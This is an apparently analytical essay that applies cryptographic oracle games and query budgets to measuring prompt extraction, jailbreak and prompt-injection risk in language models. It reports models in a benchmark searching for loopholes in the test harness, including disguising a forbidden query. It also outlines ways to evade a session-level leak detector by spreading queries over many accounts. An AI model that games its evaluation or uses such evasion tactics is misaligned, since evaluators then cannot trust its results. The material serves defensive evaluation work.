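Kaneko and Baldwin observe in *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) that many services show users a model's reasoning or its token probabilities. Providers change what they show, as OpenAI and Google did after the attack by Carlini and colleagues. The same model can also be a different oracle for developers, who may be able to request probabilities, than for users of a chat app. A game should therefore specify the interface and date it describes.

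The rules also have to specify whether all queries belong to one conversation and whether the adversary can start a new one. A decryption oracle always gives the same answer to the same ciphertext, but a language model's answer can depend on earlier turns of the conversation. A model that samples its tokens may also refuse a request once and comply the next time.

### How much one bit can reveal

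Cryptographers have learned that an attacker can completely break an encryption scheme even when each query returns only "accepted" or "refused".

Many ciphers work on blocks of a fixed length, so the sender has to fill up the last block. A common rule is to add n bytes, each with the value n, so a message three bytes short ends in 3, 3, 3. The receiver checks this padding after decrypting, and if the check fails, a server may send an error message. An attacker who can observe this has a *padding oracle*, which reveals only whether the padding was valid. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that such an oracle lets an attacker decrypt whole messages without the key.

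The attack applies to cipher block chaining (CBC), a standard way of encrypting long messages. The receiver decrypts a block by running the cipher backwards to get an intermediate value, then XORing that value with the previous ciphertext block. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ. The attacker doesn't know the intermediate value, but can replace the previous ciphertext block with anything.

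Suppose the attacker sends a made-up block followed by the block it wants to read, and changes the last byte of the made-up block until the server accepts. The decrypted text then almost certainly ends in 1, the shortest valid padding. If the server accepts the value 75, the last intermediate byte must be 75 XOR 1 = 74. If the block before it in the genuine message ended in 3, the last byte of the plaintext is 74 XOR 3 = 73, the code for the letter I.

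A byte has 256 possible values, so finding the right one takes about 128 tries on average. The attacker then fixes the last byte so that it decrypts to 2, searches for the value that makes the byte before it decrypt to 2 as well, and continues through the block in the same way. A 16-byte block takes about 16 · 128 = 2,048 queries, whereas guessing a 128-bit key would take about 10³⁸ tries.

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) describes an attack on SSL that also relies on a one-bit oracle. The server reveals whether a decrypted message has the right format, which begins with the bytes 0 and 2. The attacker can multiply the hidden message by any number without decrypting it, as in the ElGamal example. If the server accepts the result, the product must lie in a known, narrow range, which rules out most values of the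 original message.

For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher assumed that about one random ciphertext in 364,000 has the right format. The attacker needs about three such hits, which takes 1.1 million queries, and then about 11,000 more queries to narrow the range to a single number. In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. In 2001, Manger attacked the format meant to replace this one and needed only slightly more queries than the key has bits, or just over 1,000 for a 1,024-bit key.

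Vaudenay's, Bleichenbacher's and Manger's oracles all return one bit, but they reveal very different amounts about the message. Manger's reveals nearly one bit of the message per query, Vaudenay's about a sixteenth of a bit and Bleichenbacher's about a thousandth. An oracle that nearly always answers "no" reveals little each time, because the attacker expected that answer. Bleichenbacher noticed the same effect when he considered keys of an unusual length. The server would accept far more ciphertexts under such keys, so his attack would need only about 8,000 queries.

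The designers of TLS, the successor to SSL, kept the vulnerable format and tried to hide the server's reaction. Nineteen years after the original attack, Böck, Somorovsky and Young reported in *The ROBOT Attack* that they had found vulnerable servers on 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook's and PayPal's. Some servers no longer sent different error messages but still revealed the difference through timeouts or dropped connections. The team demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key.

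An attacker can also use response times as the oracle, as Bleichenbacher warned in 1998. In *Everlasting ROBOT*, Kario (2023) successfully attacked several programs using only their decryption times, and concluded that vulnerable programs are common. *The Marvin Attack*, Red Hat's web page about this work, lists dozens of affected products, with security notices as late as 2025. According to the page, an attacker can overcome a smaller time difference by taking more measurements.

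It is easy to make the same mistake when defining a game for a language model, by writing "the oracle returns the model's answer" and leaving out what else the attacker can observe, such as response time. Suppose an operator shows the same refusal whether a filter or the model rejected the request. If the filter runs before the model, its refusals arrive sooner, and the attacker can tell which defence it has to get past.

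### Measuring the leak from language models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested how much these choices matter in practice. They attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 4. The attacks had three aims: extracting the system prompt, jailbreaking the model, and recovering text that the researchers had made the model unlearn. The attacker saw one of four things:

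- the answer
- the answer and the model's reasoning
- the answer and the token scores from which the model computes its probabilities
- all of these

When the attacker saw only the model's answer, a successful attack took about a thousand queries. Adding the token scores reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped every attack after 2,000 queries, so the figure for the answer alone may be too low.

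They explain these results with a quantity from information theory. Let T be what the attacker wants to know and Z what it sees after a query. The *mutual information* I(Z;T), or I for short, is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. Halving the leak would then double the attacker's work. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of queries should fall along a line of slope −1 as the leak grows.

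The slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97 for adaptive attacks. They were between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that only kept rephrasing the request, so those attacks gained little or nothing from a larger leak. Kaneko and Baldwin write that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, although their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. With around twenty tests, one such value is likely to occur by chance, so it does little to weaken the result.

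### Why the formula is not a security bound

The formula for the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, which divides by the measured leak, fails in the simplest possible case. A correct minimum would be very useful because an operator could set the query limit below it.

Suppose T is a fair coin flip and the system reveals it. The leak is one bit, and the attacker knows T after one query. But for an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 queries.

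The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates an attacker's error rate to how much it still doesn't know. For a fair hidden bit, this inequality gives

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty about an event that has probability ε. At ε = 1%, h is about 0.08, so the attacker needs at least 0.92/I queries. With I = 1, this rounds up to one query, which is correct. Kaneko and Baldwin point out that the entropy term is smaller than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N · I must be at least log₂(1/ε), which does not follow.

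The formula is also wrong when the answers are noisy. Suppose each answer independently gives the correct bit 75% of the time. Each query then leaks about 0.19 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 35 queries, while Fano's inequality gives a minimum of five. An attacker who asks 19 times and takes the majority answer is wrong less than 1% of the time, so someone who relied on the formula and allowed 30 queries would wrongly think the bit was safe.

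For longer secrets the claim can be true, but it is weak. If T is equally likely to be any of K values, Fano's inequality gives N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I. At ε = 1%, this exceeds the formula's minimum once K is above about 210, and nearly every system prompt has far more possible values. For 16 random bytes and an oracle that returns one bit, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 126 queries. Vaudenay's attack needs about 2,048 because most of the answers provide much less than one bit of information.

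The proof also assumes that no later query leaks more than the best first query could, but an adaptive attacker can use early answers to unlock a bigger leak. For example, a system might reveal a ten-bit passcode one bit per query, and print a secret document of 1,000 random bits to anyone who enters the passcode. A first query reveals at most one bit on average, even if the attacker tries to guess the passcode, yet eleven queries reveal all 1,010 bits. For the bound to be valid, I must be the largest leak from any query at any stage of the attack.

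Measuring I is also difficult. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small network to estimate it, using three methods that each aim for a value no higher than the true one, and took the largest result. Underestimating the leak means overestimating the number of queries an attack requires, so this approach is the opposite of conservative for a defender, although they call it conservative. Setting a safe query limit requires an estimate of I that is never too low.

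The approach is doubtful for jailbreaks. Extracting a system prompt means inferring a fixed hidden value, so information theory can help estimate how long it takes. A jailbreaker is searching for any input that works, and there may be many. Someone who has copied a working prompt from the internet succeeds on the first query, even if the system has never leaked anything to them. The leak per query can affect how fast a particular search progresses, but it cannot set a minimum number of queries for all attackers.

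In the experiments, adaptive attacks needed far fewer queries when the attacker saw more of the model's output. This finding still stands because it doesn't depend on the proof. A result obtained with text alone therefore shouldn't reassure an operator who also shows token probabilities or reasoning.

### Putting a budget in the definition

*Bounded CCA2-Secure Encryption*, by Cramer, Hanaoka and colleagues, defines a game in which the adversary may make at most a fixed number q of decryption queries, counting those before and after the challenge. The game is otherwise the same as the CCA2 game. With q = 0 it is the CPA game, and a scheme that is secure for every polynomial q is secure under CCA2.

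The designer has to choose q, the number of queries allowed, before generating the keys, because the scheme depends on it. In the first construction, the receiver publishes 16kq² ordinary public keys, where k is the security parameter. The sender splits each message into 4kq shares, all of which are needed to recover it, and encrypts each share under a different key. Every ciphertext uses its own selection of keys. These selections overlap, but any q other selections together miss at least one key used for the challenge ciphertext. An adversary with q queries therefore never gets anything decrypted under that key, and the share it protects stays secret.

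With k = 128, this protection requires 204,800 public keys for a budget of ten queries and about 20 million for a budget of 100. A second construction by Cramer and colleagues has keys that grow only in proportion to q. Both constructions are proven secure only against attackers who make at most q queries.

A query budget can also make theorems fail that hold without one. The proof that indistinguishability implies non-malleability under CCA2 has an adversary decrypt every related ciphertext it can produce, which may take more queries than the budget allows. Cramer and colleagues show that for every q, there are schemes that keep messages indistinguishable to an attacker with q decryption queries but are malleable even under a chosen-plaintext attack. So anyone who adds a budget to a familiar game needs to recheck what a win or a loss implies.

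These constructions have no equivalent for language models yet, because nobody knows how to train a model that is provably safe for its first thousand queries. Operators instead limit queries by capping usage or closing accounts, and evaluators have to measure how often attackers win within that limit.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each query succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N queries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1%, that chance is about 10% after 100 queries and 63% after 1,000. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 queries, p would have to be about one in 100,000 or lower.

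Small tests can mislead for the same reason. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 attack prompts and none succeeds. At 95% confidence, this result is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3% per prompt. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who sends 1,000 prompts of the same kind would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of an operator's deployments have a flaw that lets one query in ten succeed, and the other 99% have none. The average success rate is again 0.1% per query. But after 1,000 queries the attacker has broken only the flawed deployments, so its overall success rate is 1% instead of 63%. A single average therefore can't predict the success rate for a larger budget. Evaluators should measure success at several budgets, including the largest one the operator allows.

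Attackers who learn from their failures can also do much better than the formula for independent attempts suggests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attackers could defeat twelve published defences.

### Sessions and accounts

Operators can count queries, and they can also cut off users who send suspicious ones. TLS servers did something similar when Vaudenay published his attack, ending the session after a padding error. He called this a *bomb oracle* because it explodes after a wrong guess and stops answering. In each session, the attacker therefore has a 1 in 256 chance of finding the last byte and a 1 in 65,536 chance of finding the last two.

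This works well in TLS because a new session uses new keys, so the attacker can't continue with the old ciphertext. But a system prompt usually stays the same across conversations, so an attacker who loses one session can start another and use everything it has already learned.

AdvGuard, a defence described by Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, looks for attempts to extract a system prompt over a whole session. It works in several stages:

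1. A classifier examines each query on its own and blocks obvious attempts.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. A user who keeps rewording the same request creates a growing cluster.
3. Once a cluster contains 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether it is unusually large and tightly linked.
4. If so, a neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether it looks like an attack. If it does, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

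In tests that mixed attacks with harmless queries, AdvGuard flagged between 91% and 100% of the attack queries and at most about 3.4% of the harmless ones. Nayan and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks against four open models. The attacks recovered 73% to 95% of the system prompts word for word without a defence, and at most 1% with AdvGuard.

False alarms could still be a serious problem. One query in ten was an attack in these tests, but the share is probably much lower in ordinary use. If it were one in 10,000, a million queries would include 100 attacks, and at the worst error rate AdvGuard would also flag about 34,000 harmless queries. An operator who closed accounts for flagged queries would mostly punish honest users.

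AdvGuard also treats every session separately, and its threat model excludes attackers who use several accounts. Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading an attack across accounts would require more queries and make the answers harder to combine. That may be true if the attack depends on a long conversation. But if the secret is the same for every account, one program can control all the accounts and choose each query using all the answers so far, so the attack needs more accounts but not necessarily more queries.

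An attacker who sends fewer than 30 queries from each account never triggers the session-level check. At 29 queries per account, a thousand queries would take 35 accounts, and the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic counted in its report on distillation would allow almost 700,000. The classifier for single queries would still catch some of these queries, but in one set of tests it found only 69% of attack queries without the later stages.

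A game should limit the adversary's total queries as well as its queries per session, and set the number of accounts the adversary can open. It should also define what happens after detection. The oracle might refuse that one query, end the session or close the account. The adversary sees which of these happens, so the reaction is part of the oracle's output.

### Running the game

A written specification helps only if the test follows it. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a test that does. It uses language models as the adversary and tests whether they can break encryption schemes, hash functions and digital signatures. Most of the targets in its 191 tasks are real candidates from NIST competitions.

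The model works in a container, an isolated computing environment, where it can read the scheme's source code. A controller in another container plays the challenger. It generates the keys, keeps all the secrets and answers only the queries that the game permits. Each session starts with fresh secrets. At the end, the model submits a program that has to win new games without further help, so the program can't rely on a secret the model learned while exploring.

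Keeping the secrets outside the model's container proved useful, since a model might otherwise have won by reading a file. When models failed to break a full-strength scheme, most then looked for loopholes in the test itself, for example by disguising the forbidden challenge so that the controller would decrypt it. Fluri and colleagues report that the framework allowed no such bypass.

Because one win could be luck, the benchmark runs 20 rounds of each guessing game and requires at least 17 wins, which random guessing achieves about once in 800 attempts. This makes a false claim of success unlikely, but it misses many real breaks. An adversary with an advantage of 0.5 would be disastrous for an encryption scheme, yet it would pass this test less than a quarter of the time. An evaluator who wants to show that the advantage is *small* needs many more rounds.

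The results also show that a low query budget may guarantee little. Two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, independently found how to use two queries to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme from a NIST competition. Mythos 5 also broke KINDI, a key encapsulation scheme whose designers had published a flawed proof that it was secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The model recovered the secret key by observing how decryption reacted to altered ciphertexts.

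In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues varied the budget directly. The models had to recover a secret from AIM2, the function on which the signature scheme AIMer is based, and the budget was the number of public inputs for which they could see its output. No model succeeded with 11 or 15 inputs. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 and with 150, but failed when there was no limit. The larger budget can't have made the scheme safer, because the model could have stopped after 25 inputs, so it missed an attack that it had found under tighter limits. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of security, even at the budget tested.

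The same arrangement would work for a deployed language model. The controller would hold the system prompt or the hidden bit, run the model, count queries across sessions and accounts, and return only the outputs in the specification. CryptanalysisBench deliberately excludes information that the formal game doesn't mention. But someone testing a deployed service should first find out what its real users can observe, including error messages and response times, and have the controller return that too.

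## Placing the challenge and excluding trivial wins

A query budget limits how many queries the adversary can make, but not when it makes them. An attacker who uses 1,000 queries to practise on a copy of the target is in a different position from one who uses them on the target itself, so a game has to specify when the challenge appears. It also has to rule out queries that would make a win trivial, which is easy to do for ciphertexts but hard for sentences.

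### One query before, one query after

CCA1 and CCA2 differ in whether the adversary can still query the decryption oracle after receiving the challenge. Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, use a finer scale, in which an (i, j) adversary can make at most i decryption queries before it receives the challenge and at most j afterwards. CPA is (0, 0). CCA1 allows any polynomial number of queries before the challenge and none after, and CCA2 allows any polynomial number in both phases.

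Late queries look strictly better, since the adversary can base them on the challenge. It seems that an adversary should be able to save its early queries for later and lose nothing. Phan and Pointcheval proved that this is wrong. For any m and n, they built a scheme that resists every adversary with only m early queries, however many late ones it makes. The scheme also resists every adversary with only n late queries, however many early ones it makes. But an adversary with m + 1 early and n + 1 late queries always wins. (The proof assumes that IND-CCA2 schemes exist, along with a standard kind of one-way function.)

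The idea is easiest to see with m = n = 0. The scheme has a special message µ with two properties:

- Anyone can use the public key to make a ciphertext of µ, but nobody can work out µ itself without the secret key.
- Anyone can attach a tag to a ciphertext and have the receiver check it for µ. The receiver returns µ if the ciphertext contains it, and "invalid" otherwise.

The adversary makes a ciphertext of µ and learns µ by using one early query to decrypt it. It then submits µ and another message as its test pair. When the challenge arrives, the adversary attaches the tag and uses one late query to find out whether the challenge encrypts µ.

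Without the early query, the adversary can learn µ only after it has committed to two other messages, so the check always returns "invalid". Without the late query, it can submit µ but can't check the challenge. For larger m and n, the receiver requires one chain of queries to find µ and another to check the challenge, and each query in a chain depends on the answer to the previous one.

Early queries help the adversary choose its test messages, and late ones can depend on the challenge, so neither kind can replace the other. The scheme with m = n = 0 is secure under CCA1 and under the attack that Phan and Pointcheval call CCAO2, where the oracle is available only after the challenge. Yet it fails CCA2 after two queries, one before the challenge and one after. They designed the scheme to fail, so it isn't evidence of how common such weaknesses are. But it does show that a scheme can pass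 two separate tests and still fail a combined one. If one team only practises on copies and another only attacks the live system, they can both miss a break that needs a query of each kind.

### Practice accounts and live targets

Attackers on language models also differ in when they can ask questions.

| Attacker | Before the challenge | After the challenge | Closest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
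| Plants text on a web page and never hears back | practice on their own account | nothing | CCA1 |
| Plants text and notices when an agent opens a link | practice on their own account | about one bit per visit | CCA2 with a weak oracle |
| Chats with the target, after practising elsewhere | practice on their own account | full answers | CCA2 |
| Starts only on learning that a target is valuable | nothing | full answers | CCAO2 |

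Someone who plants text can first test many drafts on an agent running on their own account. Another person's agent then reads the finished page, and the attacker may never learn what happened. This resembles CCA1, except that a CCA1 adversary sees the challenge before answering, whereas this attacker has to settle on a text without seeing the victim's request or the rest of the context.

A chat user queries the challenge deployment itself, so any of these queries might win.

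The difference can be large. Suppose an attacker has 200 candidate texts. One works 40% of the time and the others 1% of the time, but the attacker doesn't know which one is better. Planting one at random succeeds about 1.2% of the time. If the attacker first tries each text 20 times on a practice account, which takes 4,000 queries, the better one will almost certainly stand out, and planting a single copy of it then succeeds about 40% of the time. A chat user who sends each of the 200 texts to the target once, without practicing, has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

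An attacker who plants a page may also get more than one try. If ten people's agents read the page with the good text, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one agent obeys is over 99%. A game for this attacker should therefore set the number of agents that read the page as well as the number of practice queries.

It should also specify what the practice system and the target have in common. In CCA1, the oracle uses the same key as the challenge, so everything the adversary learns carries over. An attacker's own account probably runs the same model and filters as the victim's, but with different documents and tools, and perhaps a different system prompt. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can practise on a private copy without any oracle, just as anyone can encrypt with a public key. The operator can then limit j but not i.

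### Four ways to write one ban

If the adversary can query after the challenge, the game needs an exclusion rule. Bellare and colleagues conceded that the usual rule seems artificial, because the adversary has a decryption oracle but is "forbidden to use it on the one point she really cares about".

They defended the ban with the example of key exchange. In a typical protocol, one party encrypts a fresh session key and sends it to the other, who decrypts it and starts using it. An attacker who alters the ciphertext may learn something from how the receiver reacts. But an attacker who passes it on unaltered has only delivered the message, and the receiver won't reveal the key. The ban is reasonable because it denies the attacker something that the application also withholds.

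This rule is ambiguous. In *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA*, Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2015) point out that the literature contains different versions of it and that people assumed the choice made no difference. The ban can cover both phases of the attack or only the one after the challenge. It can also be a penalty, where an adversary that makes the forbidden query loses, or an exclusion, where the definition considers only adversaries that never make it. The four resulting definitions are not all equivalent for public-key encryption, but they are for key encapsulation, where the adversary submits no messages.

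A ban on early queries can matter even though nobody can deliberately ask about a ciphertext that doesn't exist yet. The adversary that learns µ by having a ciphertext of µ decrypted could break the ban by accident, because the challenger might later encrypt µ with the same random numbers and produce the same ciphertext as the challenge. The chance is minute, so under a penalty the adversary's advantage hardly changes. But a strict exclusion that covers both phases removes this adversary from the definition altogether, because it breaks the rules with nonzero probability.

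Evaluators of language models face a similar choice when an automated attacker happens to send a banned prompt. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 runs include one, and that 60 of the other 600 runs succeed. The success rate is 6% if the evaluator counts the 400 as losses and 10% if they discard them. If the oracle refuses the banned prompt and the run continues, some of the 400 may still succeed, so the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Refusal is probably the best choice for most tests, because a real attacker who wastes a query can carry on. Evaluators have to report which rule they used.

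### Replayable chosen-ciphertext security

The usual ban covers only the challenge ciphertext. Canetti, Krawczyk and Nielsen (2003), in *Relaxing Chosen-Ciphertext Security*, argue that this can make the definition too strict. Any IND-CCA2 scheme can be changed so that the sender adds a 0 to the end of every ciphertext and the receiver ignores the last bit. An adversary can then change the 0 in the challenge to a 1, ask for the decryption and win. Yet the modified scheme seems as safe as the original for most purposes. Real software has the same property when it ignores padding or accepts numbers in more than one byte order.

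Their alternative is *replayable CCA*, or RCCA. After the challenge, the oracle decrypts each query as before, but if the result is m₀ or m₁, it returns only "test". The adversary therefore gains nothing by turning the challenge into a different ciphertext of the same message. Canetti and colleagues reason that even under the strictest definition, an attacker can resend the original ciphertext, and that sending such a variant usually has the same effect.

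The rule has to cover both messages. If the oracle withheld only the message encrypted in the challenge, the adversary could encrypt m₀ itself and submit the result, and a refusal would reveal that the hidden bit was 0. The same leak is possible in any game where the referee uses hidden information to decide which queries to refuse.

A relaxed rule still has to catch harmful alterations. RWTH Aachen's *IND-CCA security* describes a mail server that receives encrypted messages, each containing a name and a text. If the name is unknown, the server returns an error message that includes the name. An attacker who can swap the two parts inside the ciphertext may get the private text back in the error message, as the "unknown user". The swapped message differs from the original, so the RCCA oracle would normally decrypt it, and the adversary would win.

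But the RCCA rule misses real attacks when there are very few possible messages. Suppose voters can only answer yes or no. A scheme encrypts each vote as two ciphertexts, the vote followed by its opposite, and the receiver reads only the first. Anyone can reverse a vote by swapping the two ciphertexts. In the RCCA game, every valid ciphertext decrypts to one of the two test messages, so the oracle never returns a decryption after the challenge, and the scheme can pass. Canetti and colleagues use a scheme of this kind to show that the guessing game is weaker than one in which the adversary wins by producing a ciphertext of the *other* test message. The two games are equivalent when the number of possible messages grows faster than any polynomial.

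Whether the relaxation is acceptable also depends on the application. Canetti and colleagues show that RCCA is sufficient for major uses of encryption such as authentication and key exchange. They make an exception for systems that compare ciphertexts directly. For example, if a voting system detects duplicate votes this way, an attacker who can alter a ciphertext without changing the vote it encrypts could copy somebody's vote unnoticed. Some applications need much less than CCA2. Huguenin-Dumittan and Vaudenay conclude in *On IND-qCCA security in the ROM and its applications* that CPA security is enough for TLS 1.3, a recent version of the web's main security protocol.

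Some disguised copies are easy to recognise, such as those in which only the padding has changed, but others are not. In *Rerandomizable RCCA Encryption*, Prabhakaran and Rosulek built the first RCCA scheme in which anyone can perfectly rerandomise a ciphertext, turning it into a fresh one with the same message. The RCCA challenger can still enforce its rule because it can decrypt with the secret key and compare the messages bit by bit.

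### Why a verbatim ban fails for language

Suppose a manufacturer's assistant reads a contract and answers questions about delivery, but must keep the price secret. The adversary chooses two contracts, the challenger loads one into the context, and the adversary asks questions and guesses which one was loaded. If one contract promises delivery in May and the other in September, the adversary can win by asking when the goods will arrive. This win doesn't show that the assistant leaks the price, because the assistant is meant to disclose delivery dates.

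Banning the question "When is delivery due?" does not exclude trivial wins, because the adversary can ask which month to keep the warehouse free and win anyway. Anyone can rephrase a question, but in the encryption game, turning the challenge into a different ciphertext with a related message requires a weakness in the scheme.

The equivalent of RCCA would be a ban on every question with the same meaning as the challenge, but the challenger has no key that turns a sentence into its meaning. A person or another model would have to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, which is less reliable than comparing two decrypted messages. Similarity, unlike equality, is also not transitive, so a series of small rewordings, each close to the one before, can end in a completely different question. An adversary can also search for wordings that the judge labels as different but the assistant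 answers in the same way.

Even a perfect judge of paraphrase would miss questions that reveal only part of the answer. "Is it before July?" doesn't mean the same as "When is delivery due?", but four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any of the twelve months. Villa and colleagues face the same difficulty with their trace check, the predicate they leave unspecified. It is better to remove the trivial win without comparing meanings.

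### A fixed set of allowed prompts

One remedy is to list the prompts the adversary may send and refuse all others. It is easy to check whether a prompt is on the list. For the contract assistant, the list might contain 50 questions about warranties, packaging and payment methods whose answers are the same under both contracts.

With a short list of questions, the evaluator may not need an adversary. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and each conversation contains just one question, the evaluator can ask all 50 questions about both contracts. These 100 runs establish with certainty whether any answer differs. Conversations of five questions have 50⁵, or about 312 million, possible sequences for each contract, so testing every sequence quickly becomes impractical as conversations get longer.

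The trivial win returns if the list is broad enough to include a question about delivery, or several questions that are harmless individually but together reveal the date. If the list is too narrow, the game tests little of what real attackers can do, since they can type whatever they like. A developer could even train the assistant to handle the 50 listed questions and leave it vulnerable to everything else. A fixed list suits services that restrict their inputs, such as those that offer only a menu of buttons. For an open text box, it mostly measures whether the assistant behaves well against attackers who make little effort.

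### Equal leakage

The second remedy leaves the adversary free to ask anything but restricts its choice of test cases. A *leakage function* defines what the system may reveal, and the challenger accepts only pairs for which this function gives the same result. For the contract assistant, this function would return everything except the price. The challenger would accept two contracts that differ only in price and reject two with different delivery dates. The adversary can ask about delivery however it likes, but the answer won't help it tell the two contracts apart.

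The original encryption game already does this by requiring two messages of the same length. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to prompts. Its system, Preempt, runs on the user's side and removes private details from a prompt before sending it to a language model. The adversary is the company that runs the model.

Preempt first labels the sensitive parts of a prompt. It encrypts names, card numbers and similar items into others of the same format, so a 16-digit card number becomes another 16-digit number. It can decrypt them when they appear in the model's reply. It instead adds random noise to ages, salaries and other numbers that the model has to calculate with.

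1. The challenger generates a secret key K and flips a fair coin to get a hidden bit b.
2. The adversary submits two prompts, ρ₀ and ρ₁. The challenger computes the leakage L(ρ₀) and L(ρ₁), and returns "invalid" if they differ.
3. Otherwise, the challenger sanitises both prompts with K and returns the sanitised version of ρ_b.
4. The adversary outputs a guess b′ and wins if b′ = b.

The advantage is 2 · Pr[b′ = b] − 1. Suppose the adversary submits these two prompts:

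- ρ₀: "I am Ada Park, aged 26. How much should I save?"
- ρ₁: "I am Tom Reed, aged 28. How much should I save?"

If L replaces each sensitive item with its type, both prompts become "I am [name], aged [age]. How much should I save?", so the pair is valid. The names have the same length, in case the encryption reveals length. The adversary might receive "I am Liv Moss, aged 27. How much should I save?" and has to say which prompt it came from. If Tom's prompt had asked about a pension instead, the leakage would have differed and the challenger would have rejected the pair.

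The adversary can learn practically nothing from the name here, but it might learn something from the age. Preempt adds noise to the age, and each additional year away from the true age multiplies the probability of an output by e^(−ε/2), where ε is a privacy setting the user chooses. With ε = 0.5, this factor is about 0.78. The adversary's best strategy is to guess Ada if the age it sees is 26 or lower, guess Tom if it is 28 or higher, and flip a coin at 27. Ignoring the ends of the age range, this gives an advantage of 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. If Tom were 62, the advantage would be about 0.99.

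Whether that second result should count against Preempt depends on what the user wanted to hide. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues chose this kind of noise because they consider a person's exact age more sensitive than whether the person is young or middle-aged. A leakage function that matches this aim would reveal a rough age band, so it would allow the pair with ages 26 and 28 and reject the one with 26 and 62.

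The security theorem for Preempt bounds the advantage by e^(lε) plus a negligible term, where l is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two prompts. This bound is never below 1, and no advantage can exceed 1, so the theorem rules out no attack.

The rules also don't limit how many pairs the adversary may submit, and with two it can win every time. It first submits Ada's prompt as both ρ₀ and ρ₁ and learns that her name becomes Liv Moss. It then submits the prompts for Ada and Tom. If Liv Moss appears again, the hidden bit is 0. This works because Preempt always encrypts the same name the same way under a user's key, which lets it decrypt replies without storing a table of names. Permitting only one pair would block this attack, but a real provider sees many prompts from the same user and can notice when a name recurs. A more accurate definition would compute the leakage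 over all prompts so far and include which items repeat.

A leakage function that reveals too much makes the game meaningless. If it returns the whole prompt, only identical prompts form a valid pair, so every adversary has advantage 0 and a sanitiser that does nothing is "secure". The same problem can be harder to notice when L uses Preempt's own labels. If the labelling program overlooks a name, the game treats that name as public and rejects any pair that differs in it, so the mistake can never lead to a win. The leakage function should therefore come from a source other than the component under test.

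Preempt also deliberately leaves out what a reader can infer from the surrounding text. A prompt that mentions "the only dentist in our village" may identify someone after the name is gone, but L passes those words through, so the adversary gets no credit for using them. L can also reveal too little. If it returned only the prompt's length, a question about savings and an equally long one about a rash would form a valid pair, and every sanitiser that leaves the question readable would fail.

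### A reference system

The third remedy is to compare the system with an ideal version where the fault can't occur. Anything the adversary could also achieve against the ideal version doesn't count. Dolev, Dwork and Naor originally defined non-malleability by such a comparison, which requires a matching *simulator* for every adversary.

Canetti and colleagues define security by comparison with an imaginary encryption service. When someone encrypts a message, the adversary chooses the ciphertext without seeing the message, and the service records the two together. When the owner asks for the decryption of that ciphertext, the service looks up the message. If the ciphertext isn't on record, the adversary decides what it decrypts to. A real scheme is secure if nobody who uses it within a larger protocol can tell it from this service. Canetti and colleagues proved this requirement equivalent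 to IND-CCA2, provided the adversary can't take over further participants while the protocol is running.

To get RCCA, they also let the adversary make an unrecorded ciphertext decrypt to the same message as a recorded one, still without learning the message. This change to the service is their main argument for the rule about "test" answers, because it shows exactly what the relaxation permits, while a list of refused queries might accidentally excuse too much. They prove that the two definitions agree for large message spaces.

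For the contract assistant, the reference could be the same assistant with the price deleted from its contract. The challenger secretly runs either the real version or the reference, and the adversary has to tell them apart. Questions about delivery get the same answer from both, so they don't help. But if the adversary asks for the price, the real assistant might refuse while the reference replies that the contract doesn't mention one. The adversary then wins without learning anything about the price. Replacing the price with a random one works better, because both versions then have a price to withhold. An evaluator can test an agent in a similar way against a reference agent that never reads the untrusted text.

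Choosing a reference carries the same risks as choosing a leakage function. If the contract also contains the quantity and the total cost, and the evaluator leaves both in the reference, either version can calculate the real price by dividing the total by the quantity. An assistant that reveals the price this way would look no worse than its reference. A reference that refuses all questions about the contract is just as unhelpful, because answering a question about delivery is enough to distinguish the real assistant from it.

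## Worked example: a secret held in a model's context

Operators put access codes, customer details and private instructions into a model's context and tell the model to keep them secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines a game called predicate inference that tests whether the model does. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no question about the context, such as "Is the secret code above 49?"

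### The game

Take a model whose system prompt contains a random two-digit code and an instruction never to reveal it.

1. The challenger draws a code and puts it into the context c.
2. The adversary picks a prompt from an allowed set. The challenger runs the model on the prompt and c, and returns the text of the reply. They do this k times, and each prompt may depend on earlier replies.
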